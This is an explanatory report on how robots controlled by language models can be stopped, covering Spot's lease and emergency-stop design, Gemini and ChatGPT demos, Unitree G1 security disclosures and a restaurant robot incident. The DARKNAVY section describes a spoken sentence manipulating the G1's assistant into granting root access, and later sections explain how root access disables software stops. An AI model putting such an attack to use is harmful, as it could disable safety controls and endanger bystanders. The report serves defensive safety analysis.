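To move Spot, a program also needs a lease, which gives it sole control of the robot or of a part such as the arm. According to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, the robot rejects movement commands from anyone else. If a language-model program takes the lease from the tablet, the operator cannot steer with the tablet until they take the lease back. Boston Dynamics tells developers to leave such forced takeovers to a person who knows what they are taking control from.

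The emergency stop's check-in message has no field for a lease in the protocol file, so a tablet registered as an endpoint can stop the robot while another program controls its movement. The ordinary command for switching off the motors is a poor substitute because, according to Boston Dynamics' *Source code for bosdyn.client.power*, it needs a lease.

The lease has its own keepalive signal. If the owner stops sending it, the lease becomes "stale" and another program may acquire it, but the documentation doesn't describe a stale lease as a reason for the robot to stop.

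A lease also doesn't limit which movements its owner can order. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*, the settings sent with a movement command include one that turns hazard detection on or off and another that forbids stairs. A developer who let a language model fill in those settings would recreate the Go2's problem. Direct control of the joints requires an additional licence, so it is harder to expose by accident.

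### The ChatGPT tour guide of 2023

In 2023, a team at Boston Dynamics turned Spot into a talking tour guide. Klingensmith, an engineer at the company, describes how a program on a laptop or desktop computer sent ChatGPT a short description of the robot's surroundings and asked for the next action. The team started with GPT-3.5 and later moved to GPT-4. The instructions offered three functions:

- "go_to" sent the robot to a named place nearby and had it say a phrase on the way.
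- "say" made it speak.
- "ask" made it put a question to the visitors and wait for the answer.

The model chose the destination, and Spot's existing navigation software did the walking. None of the three functions changed the robot's speed, obstacle avoidance or emergency stop. That list is much safer than the Go2's, but it isn't clear how strictly the program enforced it. The program ran the model's replies as Python code, and Klingensmith doesn't mention a check that they contained only those functions. Without one, the program mostly relied on the model to follow the list.

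Even with this short list, the robot did unexpected things. When someone asked who Marc Raibert (the company's founder) was, the robot suggested asking at the IT help desk, then walked there and asked the staff. When asked about its "parents", it went to the display of older robots. The model also kept telling visitors that Stretch, the company's warehouse robot, was for yoga. These responses were harmless in an office where everyone knew about the demonstration, but they show how a model can send a robot somewhere for a reason that no developer foresaw. Navigation software can avoid collisions on the way, but it cannot judge whether the robot should make the trip.

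A spoken stop would have been nearly useless. None of the three functions was a stop, the speaker had to begin with "Hey, Spot!", and replies sometimes took about six seconds, in which the robot can cover 9.6 metres at full speed. The software also ignored the microphone while the robot was talking, and "go_to" made it talk while walking, so it could have missed a visitor shouting "stop" while it was moving.

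Klingensmith notes that the demonstration also depended on OpenAI's service and the internet connection. Losing either would have cut off new orders without triggering an emergency stop, because the stop service monitors the robot's link to its endpoints, not the link to the language model.

### From talking to handling objects

At a company hackathon in 2025, engineers let Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that interprets both images and text, control a Spot with an arm. The International Business Times' *Boston Dynamics Spot Robot Masters To-Do List with Google Gemini AI* describes the resulting video, released in April 2026. In it, the robot follows a handwritten list in a living room, putting shoes on a rack, throwing away cans and collecting laundry.

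Boston Dynamics let the language model direct Spot only to move between locations, take pictures, identify objects, grasp them and put them down. Each action returned a result, such as a message that the robot could not pick something up because its hand was full, and the model used that result to choose the next step. Spot's own software handled walking, navigation and the details of each grasp. The company calls the demonstration experimental and "not a hardened application", and its instructions prohibit using Spot in homes.

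Unlike the tour guide's model, this one received camera images directly instead of one-line captions, and it could have the robot pick things up. The ability to pick things up matters more for safety, because obstacle avoidance might keep the robot from walking into a person holding a cup but won't necessarily keep the arm from reaching for the cup. The list of functions therefore needs to limit what the robot may grasp, how close to people it may do so, and where it may walk.

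The integration customers received in April 2026 is more cautious. Boston Dynamics added Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 to its inspection software, AIVI-Learning, to read gauges, count pallets and look for spills in pictures Spot has taken. A mistake by the model could leave a leak undetected, but it wouldn't directly move the robot's legs.

In July, Google released a successor for robotics. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents it as a large advance in understanding video, coordinating tools and getting several robots to work together. A model that is better at combining functions can do more with the same set of them, so developers would have to reconsider which functions are safe to offer.

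Boston Dynamics' accounts of the tour guide and the living-room demonstration don't identify the device that served as the stop endpoint, although what happens when the controlling program fails depends on which device it was.

### When the program freezes in mid-walk

Suppose a language-model program orders Spot to walk to a place 20 metres away and then freezes completely. Spot walks at 1 m/s, nothing is in its way, and nobody intervenes. The timeout is 3 seconds, and the last check-in arrived just before the freeze. For simplicity, assume Spot has already received the whole order.

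| Time after the freeze | Stop endpoint on a separate tablet | Stop endpoint inside the frozen program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The program's lease signal lapses, but the tablet keeps checking in | The lease signal and the check-ins both lapse |
| 1 s | The robot keeps walking | The robot misses its first check-in and keeps walking |
| 3 s | The robot has walked 3 m and continues | The timeout passes, and the robot starts to stop and sit |
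| 6 to 7 s | The robot has walked 6 to 7 m and continues | The robot has lost motor power, at the latest |
| 20 s | The robot arrives | The robot is still on the floor |

The separate tablet looks worse here only because nobody presses its stop button. An operator who notices the problem after one second can use it to stop the robot at once. If the endpoint is inside the frozen program, the on-screen stop button is frozen too, so the operator has to wait for the timeout or run after the robot and press the button on its back.

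A partial freeze is more dangerous. Boston Dynamics' Python software sends the check-ins from a background thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program. If the main part hangs while waiting for the language model's reply, the background thread can keep sending check-ins. The robot then walks the full 20 metres, and the program's stop button may not respond. Developers can prevent this with an optional test that runs before each check-in and ends the check-ins if the main part has stopped making progress.

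Careful programmers can run this risk too. Clearpath Robotics' *Spot ROS Driver Usage*, the guide to a driver that connects Spot to common robotics software, has the driver claim both the lease and the emergency stop. This setup is convenient and stops the robot if the whole driver crashes, but it means the operator needs another way to stop the robot.

The best protection against a freeze is to avoid 20-metre orders. Boston Dynamics encourages developers to send short-lived commands and keep resending them. If each command lasts one second, the robot travels at most about a metre after the freeze, plus its stopping distance, wherever the endpoint runs. The strongest arrangement would combine this with two endpoints, one on a tablet in the operator's hands and one in the movement program that checks whether the program is still working. The stop service supports several endpoints and applies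 the most restrictive level that any of them reports.

### What the keepalive costs

A robot that stops whenever it loses contact will also stop when only the Wi-Fi has failed. Check-ins arrive every third of the timeout, so an interruption lasting two thirds of the timeout can be enough to trigger a stop. With a timeout of 3 seconds, a dropout of 2 to 3 seconds may make Spot sit down in the middle of an inspection. Raising the timeout to 9 seconds would prevent many of these stops, but a robot at full speed could then walk 14.4 metres before reacting, instead of 4.8.

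Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* offers a more flexible response to lost contact. In its example, the robot records an event after 10 seconds without contact, starts an automatic return after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. This makes sense in an empty substation, where walking back into radio range is better than being stranded, but 25 seconds is far too long to leave the motors on near people.

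Spot is harder to stop safely on stairs. Halfway up, it has no flat surface to sit on, so even the gentle sequence may make it fall, and an immediate power cut very likely will. Spot weighs almost 47 kg with its maximum load of 14 kg, so a fall would seriously endanger anyone below. Concrete stairwells also tend to have poor reception, which makes a false stop more likely. A customer can forbid stairs in the robot's settings, or keep people off them while it climbs.

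The main drawback is probably that the stop depends on correct set-up. Since release 3.3, Spot's motors can run without a configured stop endpoint, which earlier releases required. Registering an endpoint still creates a keepalive policy automatically, but a program can remove that policy at any time. The timeout can also be set as high as 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. Spot's battery typically lasts 90 minutes, so at that setting it would run out long before the stop took effect.

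Boston Dynamics (2023) tells customers in its lease terms that safe use depends on following the documentation. A background thread can hide a frozen program, so customers can't confirm that the stop works just by reading the settings. Before letting a language model move the robot near people, a customer should deliberately freeze the program while the robot walks in an empty room, then repeat the test by interrupting the wireless link.

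## What security disclosures showed about the Unitree G1 humanoid

Boston Dynamics designed Spot's stop service to handle frozen programs and dropped connections. A robot is much harder to stop when an intruder controls the computer that is supposed to carry out the stop. Between September 2025 and August 2026, security researchers disclosed three sets of flaws that could give an intruder this kind of control over Unitree's G1 humanoid.

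The G1 is 1.27 metres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms and moves at up to 2 m/s, according to MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree G1 User Manual*. Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) gives a price of $20,000 and notes that research labs and universities increasingly use such robots.

### Speech and balance on one computer

Since firmware version 1.3.0, the G1's voice assistant has used a GPT model. With an internet connection, the owner can chat with the robot, ask for music or order an action. Unitree's instructions for the assistant don't list the actions, so it is unclear which motion functions the model can call. The most likely candidates seem to be the handheld controller's ready-made gestures, such as a wave and a handshake. Without a connection, the assistant switches to an offline voice mode.

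The robot's internal design matters more for safety than the choice of model. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took a G1 apart and mapped its software. One master program on the main computer supervises 26 smaller programs, called services, and can start, stop or restart them. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Service | What it does |
|---|---|
| Voice service | Captures speech from the microphones |
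| Chat service | Links the conversation to a company's servers |
| Motion service | Acts as the locomotion controller |
| State estimator | Works out the robot's posture and movement for the motion service |
| App bridge | Connects the phone app to the robot |
| Bluetooth service | Lets a phone set up the robot's Wi-Fi |

The voice service uses about 1.15 GB of memory, more than eight times as much as the motion service. The services communicate over an internal message bus, a shared channel where programs publish data or commands for other programs to read. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, reports that messages on this bus are unencrypted and that the chat service's cloud connection can carry control messages as well as conversation.

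On the G1, the chat service and the locomotion controller run under the same master program. An assistant that can trigger actions needs some connection to the motors, but Unitree could have limited that connection, for instance by running the assistant on a separate computer that can request only a few gestures.

Some G1 models have a second computer for developers' own programs. MYBOTSHOP gives owners a login for it, but not for the computer that controls movement. This protects the locomotion controller from a developer's mistakes, but not from a flaw in the chat service, because Unitree put that service on the same computer as the controller.

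Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, calls the G1's protections the most mature the company has seen in a commercial robot. For example, the robot encrypts its settings files and generates new passwords each time it starts. These measures are meant to keep intruders out, but they do little to limit what an intruder can reach after getting in.

### The interrupt button does not stop the legs

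The G1's controller has a button combination, L1 and Select, that Unitree calls "forced interrupt". Unitree describes it only as a way to stop sound. The robot hears badly while it is telling a story or playing music, so the owner can either wait for it to finish or press the buttons to stop playback. Nothing in the instructions suggests that the combination also stops the robot's movement, but an owner who remembers only the name might try it while the robot is walking towards someone.

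Pressing L2 and B together does stop the robot, using the same damping command as on the Go2. Unitree calls this the emergency stop and says it works even in debug mode, when the built-in motion program is off and a developer's program controls the joints. Unitree warns in its quick-start guide that the G1 then loses its balance and falls, though MYBOTSHOP describes the fall as slow. The robot is 1.27 metres tall, so it can land on anyone within about that distance.

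Other button combinations on the controller are easy to press by mistake. Pressing L2 and Y selects zero torque, which leaves the joints with no resistance, so the robot presumably falls faster than in damping. Pressing L2 and X makes a robot that is lying down get up. The combinations also depend on the software version. Unitree publishes separate button stickers for several versions, and its quick-start guide uses L1 and A for damping in one procedure and L2 and B in another. Operators should test the stop after every update, with the robot hanging from a support frame, before relying on it near people.

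A spoken stop is a poor alternative to the controller. Unitree recommends speaking from directly in front of the robot, within one metre. At its top speed, the G1 covers that metre in half a second, barely enough time to say "stop". In noisy places, Unitree suggests holding down two buttons on the controller while speaking, but someone holding the controller should use it to put the robot into damping instead.

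Unitree's controller and quick-start instructions don't cover what a walking G1 does when it loses the controller's signal. The built-in motion program regularly sends zero-speed commands while nobody is using the controller, so the robot may stop and stand still. But without the signal, the damping command could not reach it.

All of this assumes that the robot's software is doing what Unitree wrote it to do.

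### UniPwn: root access from within Bluetooth range

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of flaws in how Unitree's robots receive Wi-Fi settings from a phone over Bluetooth. The flaws let anyone within Bluetooth range get root access, which is full control of a computer, including the ability to change or disable its safety software. According to *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), they affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, which share firmware.

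The robots checked who was connecting, but they all relied on the same built-in encryption keys, which Makris had already made public in July, so a stranger's phone could pass a check meant for the owner's. The set-up software could then execute text in the Wi-Fi settings as commands, which let the stranger run programs on the robot.

The researchers' published demonstration only rebooted the robot. A reboot would be a nuisance on a robot dog that is lying down, but a G1 rebooted in mid-stride would probably collapse, because it takes about a minute to start and comes up in zero torque. Makris told IEEE RAS that an intruder could also plant software that runs at every start and prevents the owner from installing new firmware. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the security research group AHA!, describes an intruder walking one robot towards others to take those over as well. Root access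 makes this plausible, but it is a much more demanding attack than a reboot, and the advisory presents it as a scenario rather than a test result.

Unitree handled the report badly. Makris and Finisterre contacted the company in May 2025. According to AHA!, Unitree told them on 20 July that a fix might take years and stopped replying that month. On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not fix the flaw. Unitree may have completed fixes that it had not yet released, but owners were still exposed in the meantime.

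*Beyond Model Jailbreak*, an independent audit of the Go2, reported in December 2025 that the robot had hard-coded keys and a predictable exchange for approving connections. The auditors may have tested older firmware, so this doesn't prove that Unitree still hadn't released its fix.

Even a released fix might not repair a robot that an intruder has already altered. Makris warned that updates could be blocked, and NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes updates so weakly protected that a Unitree robot would accept one that someone had altered. The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling in late February 2026.

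In an interview with IEEE RAS, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn Bluetooth off until Unitree fixed the flaws, but conceded that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". Few buyers can do that. If the isolated network has no internet access, owners also lose the GPT assistant, which may be the reason they bought the robot.

### DARKNAVY: root access from a spoken sentence

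UniPwn did not involve the voice assistant, but a few weeks later, researchers from DARKNAVY, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, broke into a Unitree humanoid by talking to it. They did so at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, and then used that robot to infect others, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025).

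The company's researchers gave their own account in December at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao write that one spoken or typed sentence was enough to manipulate the robot's built-in assistant and then gain root access.

Security failed between the language model's output and the computer that acts on it. If the model could only choose from a short list of motion functions, someone who manipulated it might make the robot wave at the wrong moment but couldn't rewrite the robot's software. On the Unitree humanoid, either the assistant had far more authority than it needed or the software around it mishandled the model's output. It is unclear from the summary of the talk which was the case. Either way, removing the path from the conversation to root access would help more than training the model to refuse such sentences.

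DARKNAVY combined this with a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service. Qu and colleagues report that the cloud flaw let them take over any G1 connected to the internet, so an intruder didn't have to be within earshot or Bluetooth range. They also unlocked movements that Unitree's firmware blocks on cheaper models such as the G1 Air, so firmware limits on movement last only as long as nobody can change the firmware.

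Qiao (2025), a reporter at the business news outlet Yicai, describes such a takeover in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*. Qu Shipei of DARKNAVY demonstrated it for Qiao on a Unitree humanoid. After about a minute, the light on the robot's head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. On Qu's command, it then rushed at Qiao, swinging its fist. On Unitree's G1, a blue light means normal operation, orange means damping and red means an error.

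Xiao Xuangan, a colleague of Qu's, told Qiao that the attacker first gains control of the robot remotely and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, said the second step is possible because Unitree has often shipped its robots with remote login and low-level control enabled, since it sells many of them to researchers and hobbyists. Manufacturers of mature products such as cars usually turn these features off.

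Of the three disclosures, this one is the best evidence that an intruder can keep the operator from stopping the robot, because an outside reporter saw the robot ignore its controller. It is still a single demonstration, staged by a company that sells security services. Qiao doesn't report whether anyone pressed the damping combination while the robot was charging, or how Qu eventually stopped it. DARKNAVY has described how a spoken sentence can lead to root access, but Qiao doesn't say that this takeover began with one, so the evidence doesn't show that a sentence caused the charge.

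According to Qiao, Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025, but two of its Chinese competitors, Deep Robotics and EngineAI, had not yet done so. Neither Qiao's article nor the summary of the talk mentions a fix for the flaw in the assistant.

### UniBLEed: a route through the chat service

On 27 August 2026, after about three months of work, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two separate routes to root access on the G1 EDU, the version for developers and universities. Laflamme called the Bluetooth route UniBLEed, and the name is now also used for the whole disclosure.

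The less publicised attack route is the chat service, which accepts files containing extra information for the assistant but barely checked where on the robot it saved them. An intruder on the same network could exploit this to run a program with root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government database, rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10 and lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

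This route exploits a mistake in the ordinary software around the language model, so it doesn't require anyone to speak to the robot or trick the model. Even a model that never broke a rule would not have prevented it. When a manufacturer adds an assistant to a robot, it also adds file uploads, network connections and background services. If these run on the same computer as the locomotion controller, a flaw in any of them can be as dangerous as a flaw in the walking software, although the people who write a chat feature may not think of it as safety-critical.

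The other route began over Bluetooth, without pairing or a password. Unlike UniPwn, it required a secret key specific to the robot. The robot gave out this key only in encrypted form, but Unitree's servers decrypted it for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether the account belonged to the robot's owner. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Laflamme used the key and further flaws in the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi software to gain root access to the computer that runs locomotion.

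Giving each robot its own key is a clear improvement on the shared keys of 2025, and it suggests that Unitree had at least partly responded to UniPwn. But the protection depended on a check that Unitree's servers did not perform. The Wi-Fi set-up, which UniPwn had already exploited, was again one of the weak points.

Unitree handled the report much better this time. Between 1 July and 6 August 2026, it added the missing ownership check, so its servers now return a robot's key only to an account linked to that robot. Because the check runs on the servers, it protected every G1 at once, without owners installing anything. Unitree also paid Laflamme $4,000 for the Bluetooth route and $1,000 for the chat service. According to Paganini, Laflamme described the cooperation as close to ideal.

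The check fixed only part of the problem. When Laflamme published, an owner could still obtain the key to their own robot, and the underlying Bluetooth flaws remained. The check also doesn't appear to protect against the route through the chat service, because that route doesn't use Unitree's key service. The Hacker News could not verify that any firmware release fixed either route, and Unitree doesn't appear to have named such a release since. Owners therefore can't tell from a version number whether their robot is safe.

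Laflamme also warned that the Bluetooth attack was "wormable", meaning that one compromised G1 could pass it to the next one in range, and so on indefinitely (Novel Bits, *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots*, 2026). Laflamme's test on two robots in the same room shows that one G1 can infect another, but it gives little evidence of how far an infection would spread through a warehouse, where robots may have different firmware, be switched off or stand too far apart.

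The ownership check should now make it much harder for an infection to spread between robots with different owners. It may help less in a laboratory that has linked all its robots to one account, since an intruder with access to that account could probably obtain all their keys.

### Why root access defeats a software stop

Laflamme warned that an intruder could disable the G1's collision detection and other safety checks. Paganini quotes the warning without reporting a test of it, but it follows from what root access allows. Someone with root access to the computer that runs obstacle avoidance can end the program, change the distance at which it reacts, or send commands to the motors without going through it. The same applies to a speed limit or any other check that runs on that computer.

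The damping command is probably vulnerable too. The controller sends it by radio to the robot, where some program or chip has to recognise it and tell the motors to stop driving the joints. An intruder who can make the robot ignore the command doesn't need to jam the radio. Unitree promises that damping works in debug mode, which suggests that the command doesn't depend on the main motion program. This helps when a developer's own code goes wrong, because that code isn't meant to interfere with the stop, but an intruder may interfere with it on purpose.

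Unitree doesn't explain in its instructions how the damping command reaches the motors. An attacker with root access to the main computer could almost certainly block the command if it passes through software there, but might not be able to if a separate chip receives it and controls the motors' power directly. Qiao saw the robot fail to respond to its controller, which suggests that the command passes through the main computer, although Unitree may have changed the design since.

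A keepalive signal has the same weakness, because an intruder who controls the program that checks for it can make that program report that the signal arrived. To withstand root access, the circuit that checks for the signal and the switch that cuts the power must be outside the main computer, and that computer must be unable to reprogram them.

The lock on the Go2's internal computer is a reasonable defence against a model that makes mistakes, but UniPwn gave intruders root access on that robot too.

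These disclosures don't show that hacked humanoids are already a common danger. All three came from researchers, and Mayoral-Vilches quotes an earlier survey that found no major documented cyberattack on a humanoid. The security researcher Xu Zikai told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured a person's foot and that a robot dog had slammed into children at a Beijing conference in August 2025. Qiao's article doesn't blame hackers for either accident. For most owners, a programming error or a misunderstood order is still more likely to cause injury than an intruder is. Root access is a serious problem because it disables several protections at once, including those meant to catch ordinary errors.

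### Which stops would remain

The stops most likely to survive an intruder are those that don't pass through the robot's software.

| Way of stopping | What must work | If an intruder controls the main computer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken stop | Microphones, voice service and, for free speech, the network | The intruder can block it |
| Damping from the controller | Radio link, the robot's receiver and motor electronics, probably software | The intruder can probably block it |
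| Power button on the battery | A person who can hold it for more than 2 seconds | It probably works |
| Removing the battery | A person who can release the clip and pull | It works |

The power button is on the battery, so it may well cut the power without going through the robot's computer. But MYBOTSHOP's manual doesn't explain the circuit, and on some devices software can block a shutdown triggered by a long press. Unless Unitree confirms it, an owner can't safely assume that the button will turn off the robot if an intruder controls its computer.

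Removing the battery is certain to stop the G1 because its motors have no other source of power, but it is also the hardest method to use. The battery sits in the robot's side, and MYBOTSHOP tells owners to shut the robot down first, then hold down the clip with both hands and remove the battery gently. Switching off a standing G1 takes two people, even when it is behaving normally. One holds it between the legs and by a bracket behind the shoulders, the other presses the damping combination, and together they lower it to the ground. MYBOTSHOP marks this procedure as dangerous and doesn't recommend it.

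Holding down the power button or pulling out the battery would be much more dangerous if the robot were swinging its fists. The button must be held for two seconds, and the G1 can walk 4 metres in that time at 2 m/s. Anyone pulling out the battery must stand where the robot could hit them or fall on them, and the 35-kilogram robot drops as soon as it loses power. Staff at one restaurant had trouble restraining a humanoid that was only dancing. It would usually be wiser to move everyone away and close a door than to grab the robot. The battery lasts about two hours, so waiting for it to run out is practical only if the robot is already shut in.

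People who test or demonstrate a G1 can avoid this situation. The robot has shoulder buckles for hanging it from a protective frame, and Unitree recommends hanging it this way for one of its startup methods. A rope left attached during a test limits how far the robot can go, whatever its software does. If the robot has to walk freely in a demonstration, a barrier can keep the audience farther away than it can reach or fall.

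Manufacturers could do better by putting a switch between the battery and the motors and giving it its own radio receiver, much as the designers of the rescue robot Athena did. Turning off the motors this way would still make a humanoid fall, but the operator could do it from several metres away. For the switch to withstand an intruder, its receiver would need a key that the robot's main computer cannot read or change.

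## Why restaurant staff struggled to stop a dancing humanoid

Staff at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, had to wrestle with a humanoid robot that was dancing among the diners. There is no sign that anyone had hacked it. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) dates the incident to a few weeks before 18 March 2026.

The robot danced too close to a table and knocked plates and chopsticks to the floor. One employee grabbed it from behind while trying to open its control app on a phone. Two more joined in, and all three had to keep ducking its sauce-covered hands. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes the robot marching in place while they held it. The staff eventually deactivated it, and it froze mid-move. According to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware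 flying*, it had carried on for about a minute after hitting the table.

An employee said the only consequence was a few spilled sauces. The incident could have been much worse, because hot pot diners cook their food at the table in boiling broth.

### Two explanations, and no language model in either

The employee said someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance during a normal performance. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos* reports that a staff member started it by pressing the wrong button.

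Haidilao denied that the robot had malfunctioned. It told NBC News that the robot's actions were preprogrammed and that the limited space had affected its movement, according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*. Boran adds in *The robot didn't go rogue* that Haidilao described the robot as being in "celebration mode".

| | Employee's account | Haidilao's statement |
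|---|---|---|
| What the robot was doing | A more vigorous dance than anyone intended | A preprogrammed routine in "celebration mode" |
| What went wrong | Someone started it by accident | Someone had moved the robot close to a table at a guest's request |
| What might have prevented it | A dance that is harder to start by mistake | A clear area that guests can't talk staff out of |

Both accounts could be true. "Celebration mode" may be the company's name for the vigorous dance, and a dance that is harmless in an open space can easily hit things beside a table. Haidilao has an interest in denying a fault, but the employee didn't blame one either. KTVU reported that it was unclear whether a software glitch contributed.

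No source attributes the incident to a language model or mentions a spoken command. But staff would have had the same problem if a language model had started the dance, because they would still have had to find a way to stop a robot that was already moving.

### The stops on an AgiBot X2

The robot was apparently an X2, according to The American Bazaar. The X2 is a humanoid from the Chinese company AgiBot that is 1.31 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. The employee said the restaurant's robot can make a heart shape with its hands, give high-fives and shake hands, and AgiBot lists all three gestures for the X2. This is only weak evidence, because many other humanoids can do the same. If the robot was a different model, the staff may have had different controls.

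AgiBot's manual for the X2 describes these ways to stop it:

| Control | What a person does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop on the controller | Presses L1, R1 and Create together | The joints go slack and the robot collapses |
| Damping on the controller | Presses L2, R2 and Create together | The robot sinks slowly and may fall |
| Emergency stop or damping in the phone app | Taps a button at the upper left, then confirms | The same as on the controller |
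| Power button on the battery | Presses briefly, then holds for about 5 seconds | The robot shuts down and falls if nothing supports it |
| Voice | AgiBot lists no phrase for stopping | Nothing, as far as the list goes |

On its safety page, AgiBot tells users to learn where the emergency stop button is on the remote control. But the remote is a PlayStation 5 controller, and according to the instructions, the emergency stop is a combination of three buttons. Unitree's robots use two, and ISO's phrase "single human action" suggests there should be one.

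The combination is also easy to confuse with others. Pressing Create, L1 and R1 together makes the robot collapse, but pressing Create, L1 and one of the four action buttons makes it wave, shake hands, blow a kiss or salute. Someone who grabs the controller in a panic could easily press the wrong third button.

The X2's emergency stop is its zero-torque mode, so it presumably depends on the robot's software to release the joints. Pressing L2 and X cancels the stop and puts the robot into a standing or sitting posture (the manual gives both), so resetting the stop can move the joints, contrary to ISO's rule.

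The X2 also has an emergency state, which it enters automatically when it detects an emergency, according to AgiBot's *5.6 System Modes and Developer Modes*. The robot then stays locked until it receives a specific release. A developer's program cannot trigger the state. AgiBot doesn't define "emergency" in that document, so it is unclear whether hitting a table would count.

Voice is the weakest option for stopping the robot. AgiBot's spoken commands cover gestures, facial expressions, waist turns and short walks, such as two steps forward, but they don't include "stop" or a dance. The voice control described in the manual also needs a network connection and accepts speech only through an external clip-on microphone, so a diner shouting from the next table would probably have no effect. AgiBot planned to add support for the built-in microphone, with a wake word, in a later update.

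The short list at least limits what a misheard sentence can do. AgiBot also ranks the handheld controller above the app, and the app above voice. But according to AgiBot's *5.1.3 MC Control Signal Configuration*, a developer's program can register itself with a higher priority than the controller. If that program passed on commands from a language model, an operator could not steer the robot away from someone while those commands kept coming. The emergency stop should still work, because the ranking covers only continuous commands such as walking.

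### What the staff could have reached

The staff apparently had the phone app, since one of them was trying to use it. They may also have had the controller, since The Daily Beast describes them fumbling with a remote control, though that could mean the phone. The video shows that nobody stopped the robot quickly, but not whether it had an emergency stop. The American Bazaar suggests that it may have had a kill switch that the staff didn't know how to operate.

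Stopping an X2 through the app takes two taps once the right screen is open. Even with time to unlock the phone and find the app, a minute is a long time for this. Perhaps the employee didn't know which screen to use, the phone had to reconnect to the robot first, or it was hard to use the phone with one hand while holding the robot with the other. AgiBot's request for confirmation helps prevent an accidental touch from making the robot collapse, but it also adds a step in a real emergency.

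The employee behind the robot was probably close to the power button, which is on the battery in the robot's back, but holding it for five seconds while the robot danced would have been difficult. AgiBot also forbids physical intervention until the robot has stopped and is switched off, so staff were not supposed to use this button while the robot danced, or to intervene as they did. The rule is sensible because the X2's strongest joints can produce 120 newton metres of torque. At the end of a leg 0.6 metres long (a guess), that is a force of 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms.

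The robot froze in position when the dance ended. Either of the stops intended for emergencies, zero torque or damping, would have made an X2 go limp, so the staff probably cancelled the dance or switched to a mode that locks the joints, such as the X2's standing preparation mode.

That may have been the better outcome. AgiBot recommends a protective frame around the robot when someone uses the emergency stop, which is hardly practical in a dining room. Without a frame, the stop would make the 35-kilogram robot fall beside a table of boiling broth. A locked pose keeps the robot off the table but leaves the motors powered, and the X2 doesn't balance itself in this mode, so somebody still has to hold it. Three people were already holding it, so they could have pulled it clear of the table and then put it into damping.

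Keeping the robot away from the table would have been easier than any of this. In its X2 manual, AgiBot tells users to keep at least one metre around the robot free of people and objects during performances. If the restaurant's robot was an X2, moving it up to a table broke that rule before the dance began. Another page of the manual gives a safe distance of 50 centimetres, though AgiBot's online edition gives one metre there.

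### A dance may not need a connection

While someone is steering the X2, it stops walking if one second passes without a new movement command. This works much like a keepalive signal. At AgiBot's recommended limit for daily use, 0.8 m/s, and with the braking assumed earlier (3 m/s²), the robot would travel

$$0.8 \times 1 + \frac{0.8^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 0.9\ \text{m}$$

after the last command, which just fits within the one-metre clearance. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, it would travel about 1.9 metres.

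AgiBot's rules on priorities and timeouts apply to continuous commands, but a dance is a preset motion, which the robot carries out by itself after a single order. An X2 that loses its connection mid-dance may therefore finish the dance. Depending on a setting, it may also reject a request for another preset motion until the current one ends, so an employee who tapped "wave" to replace the dance with something gentler might get no response.

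### The robot that kept moving on its back

In August 2026, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell over during a demonstration and thrashed on the floor. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* reports that its remote-control connection had apparently failed. Several engineers tried to restrain it but struggled to power it down. According to an opinion column in Mint, they had to pin it down to switch it off.

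The fall and the thrashing are well documented. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026), in *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу*, cites a video report by the Chinese portal Cnwest, and NDTV describes several videos. The evidence for the cause is much weaker. NDTV quotes a social media post claiming that the remote "reportedly died", but it names neither the robot's maker nor anyone who examined the robot. A crash in the robot's software could have looked the same to the operators, since the robot would have stopped responding even if the remote was working.

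If the connection did fail, a keepalive signal might not have been enough. A humanoid that loses its connection while standing needs its motors on to stay upright. After a fall, the same software may keep driving the legs even though the robot can't regain its balance, which is one possible explanation for the thrashing. The robot therefore also has to detect the fall and relax its joints without waiting for a command. The X2 still accepts a damping command after a fall, but only if the command can reach it.

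UBTECH, another maker of humanoids, gives operators of its Walker robot a backup in case the remote doesn't work. They first press a key on the remote that stiffens all the joints. If that doesn't stop the robot in time, they press an emergency stop button on its back, which cuts the power. Viewers of the Cupertino video asked for something similar. In *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, Jacobs quotes one who wondered why the robot had no big red button on its back.

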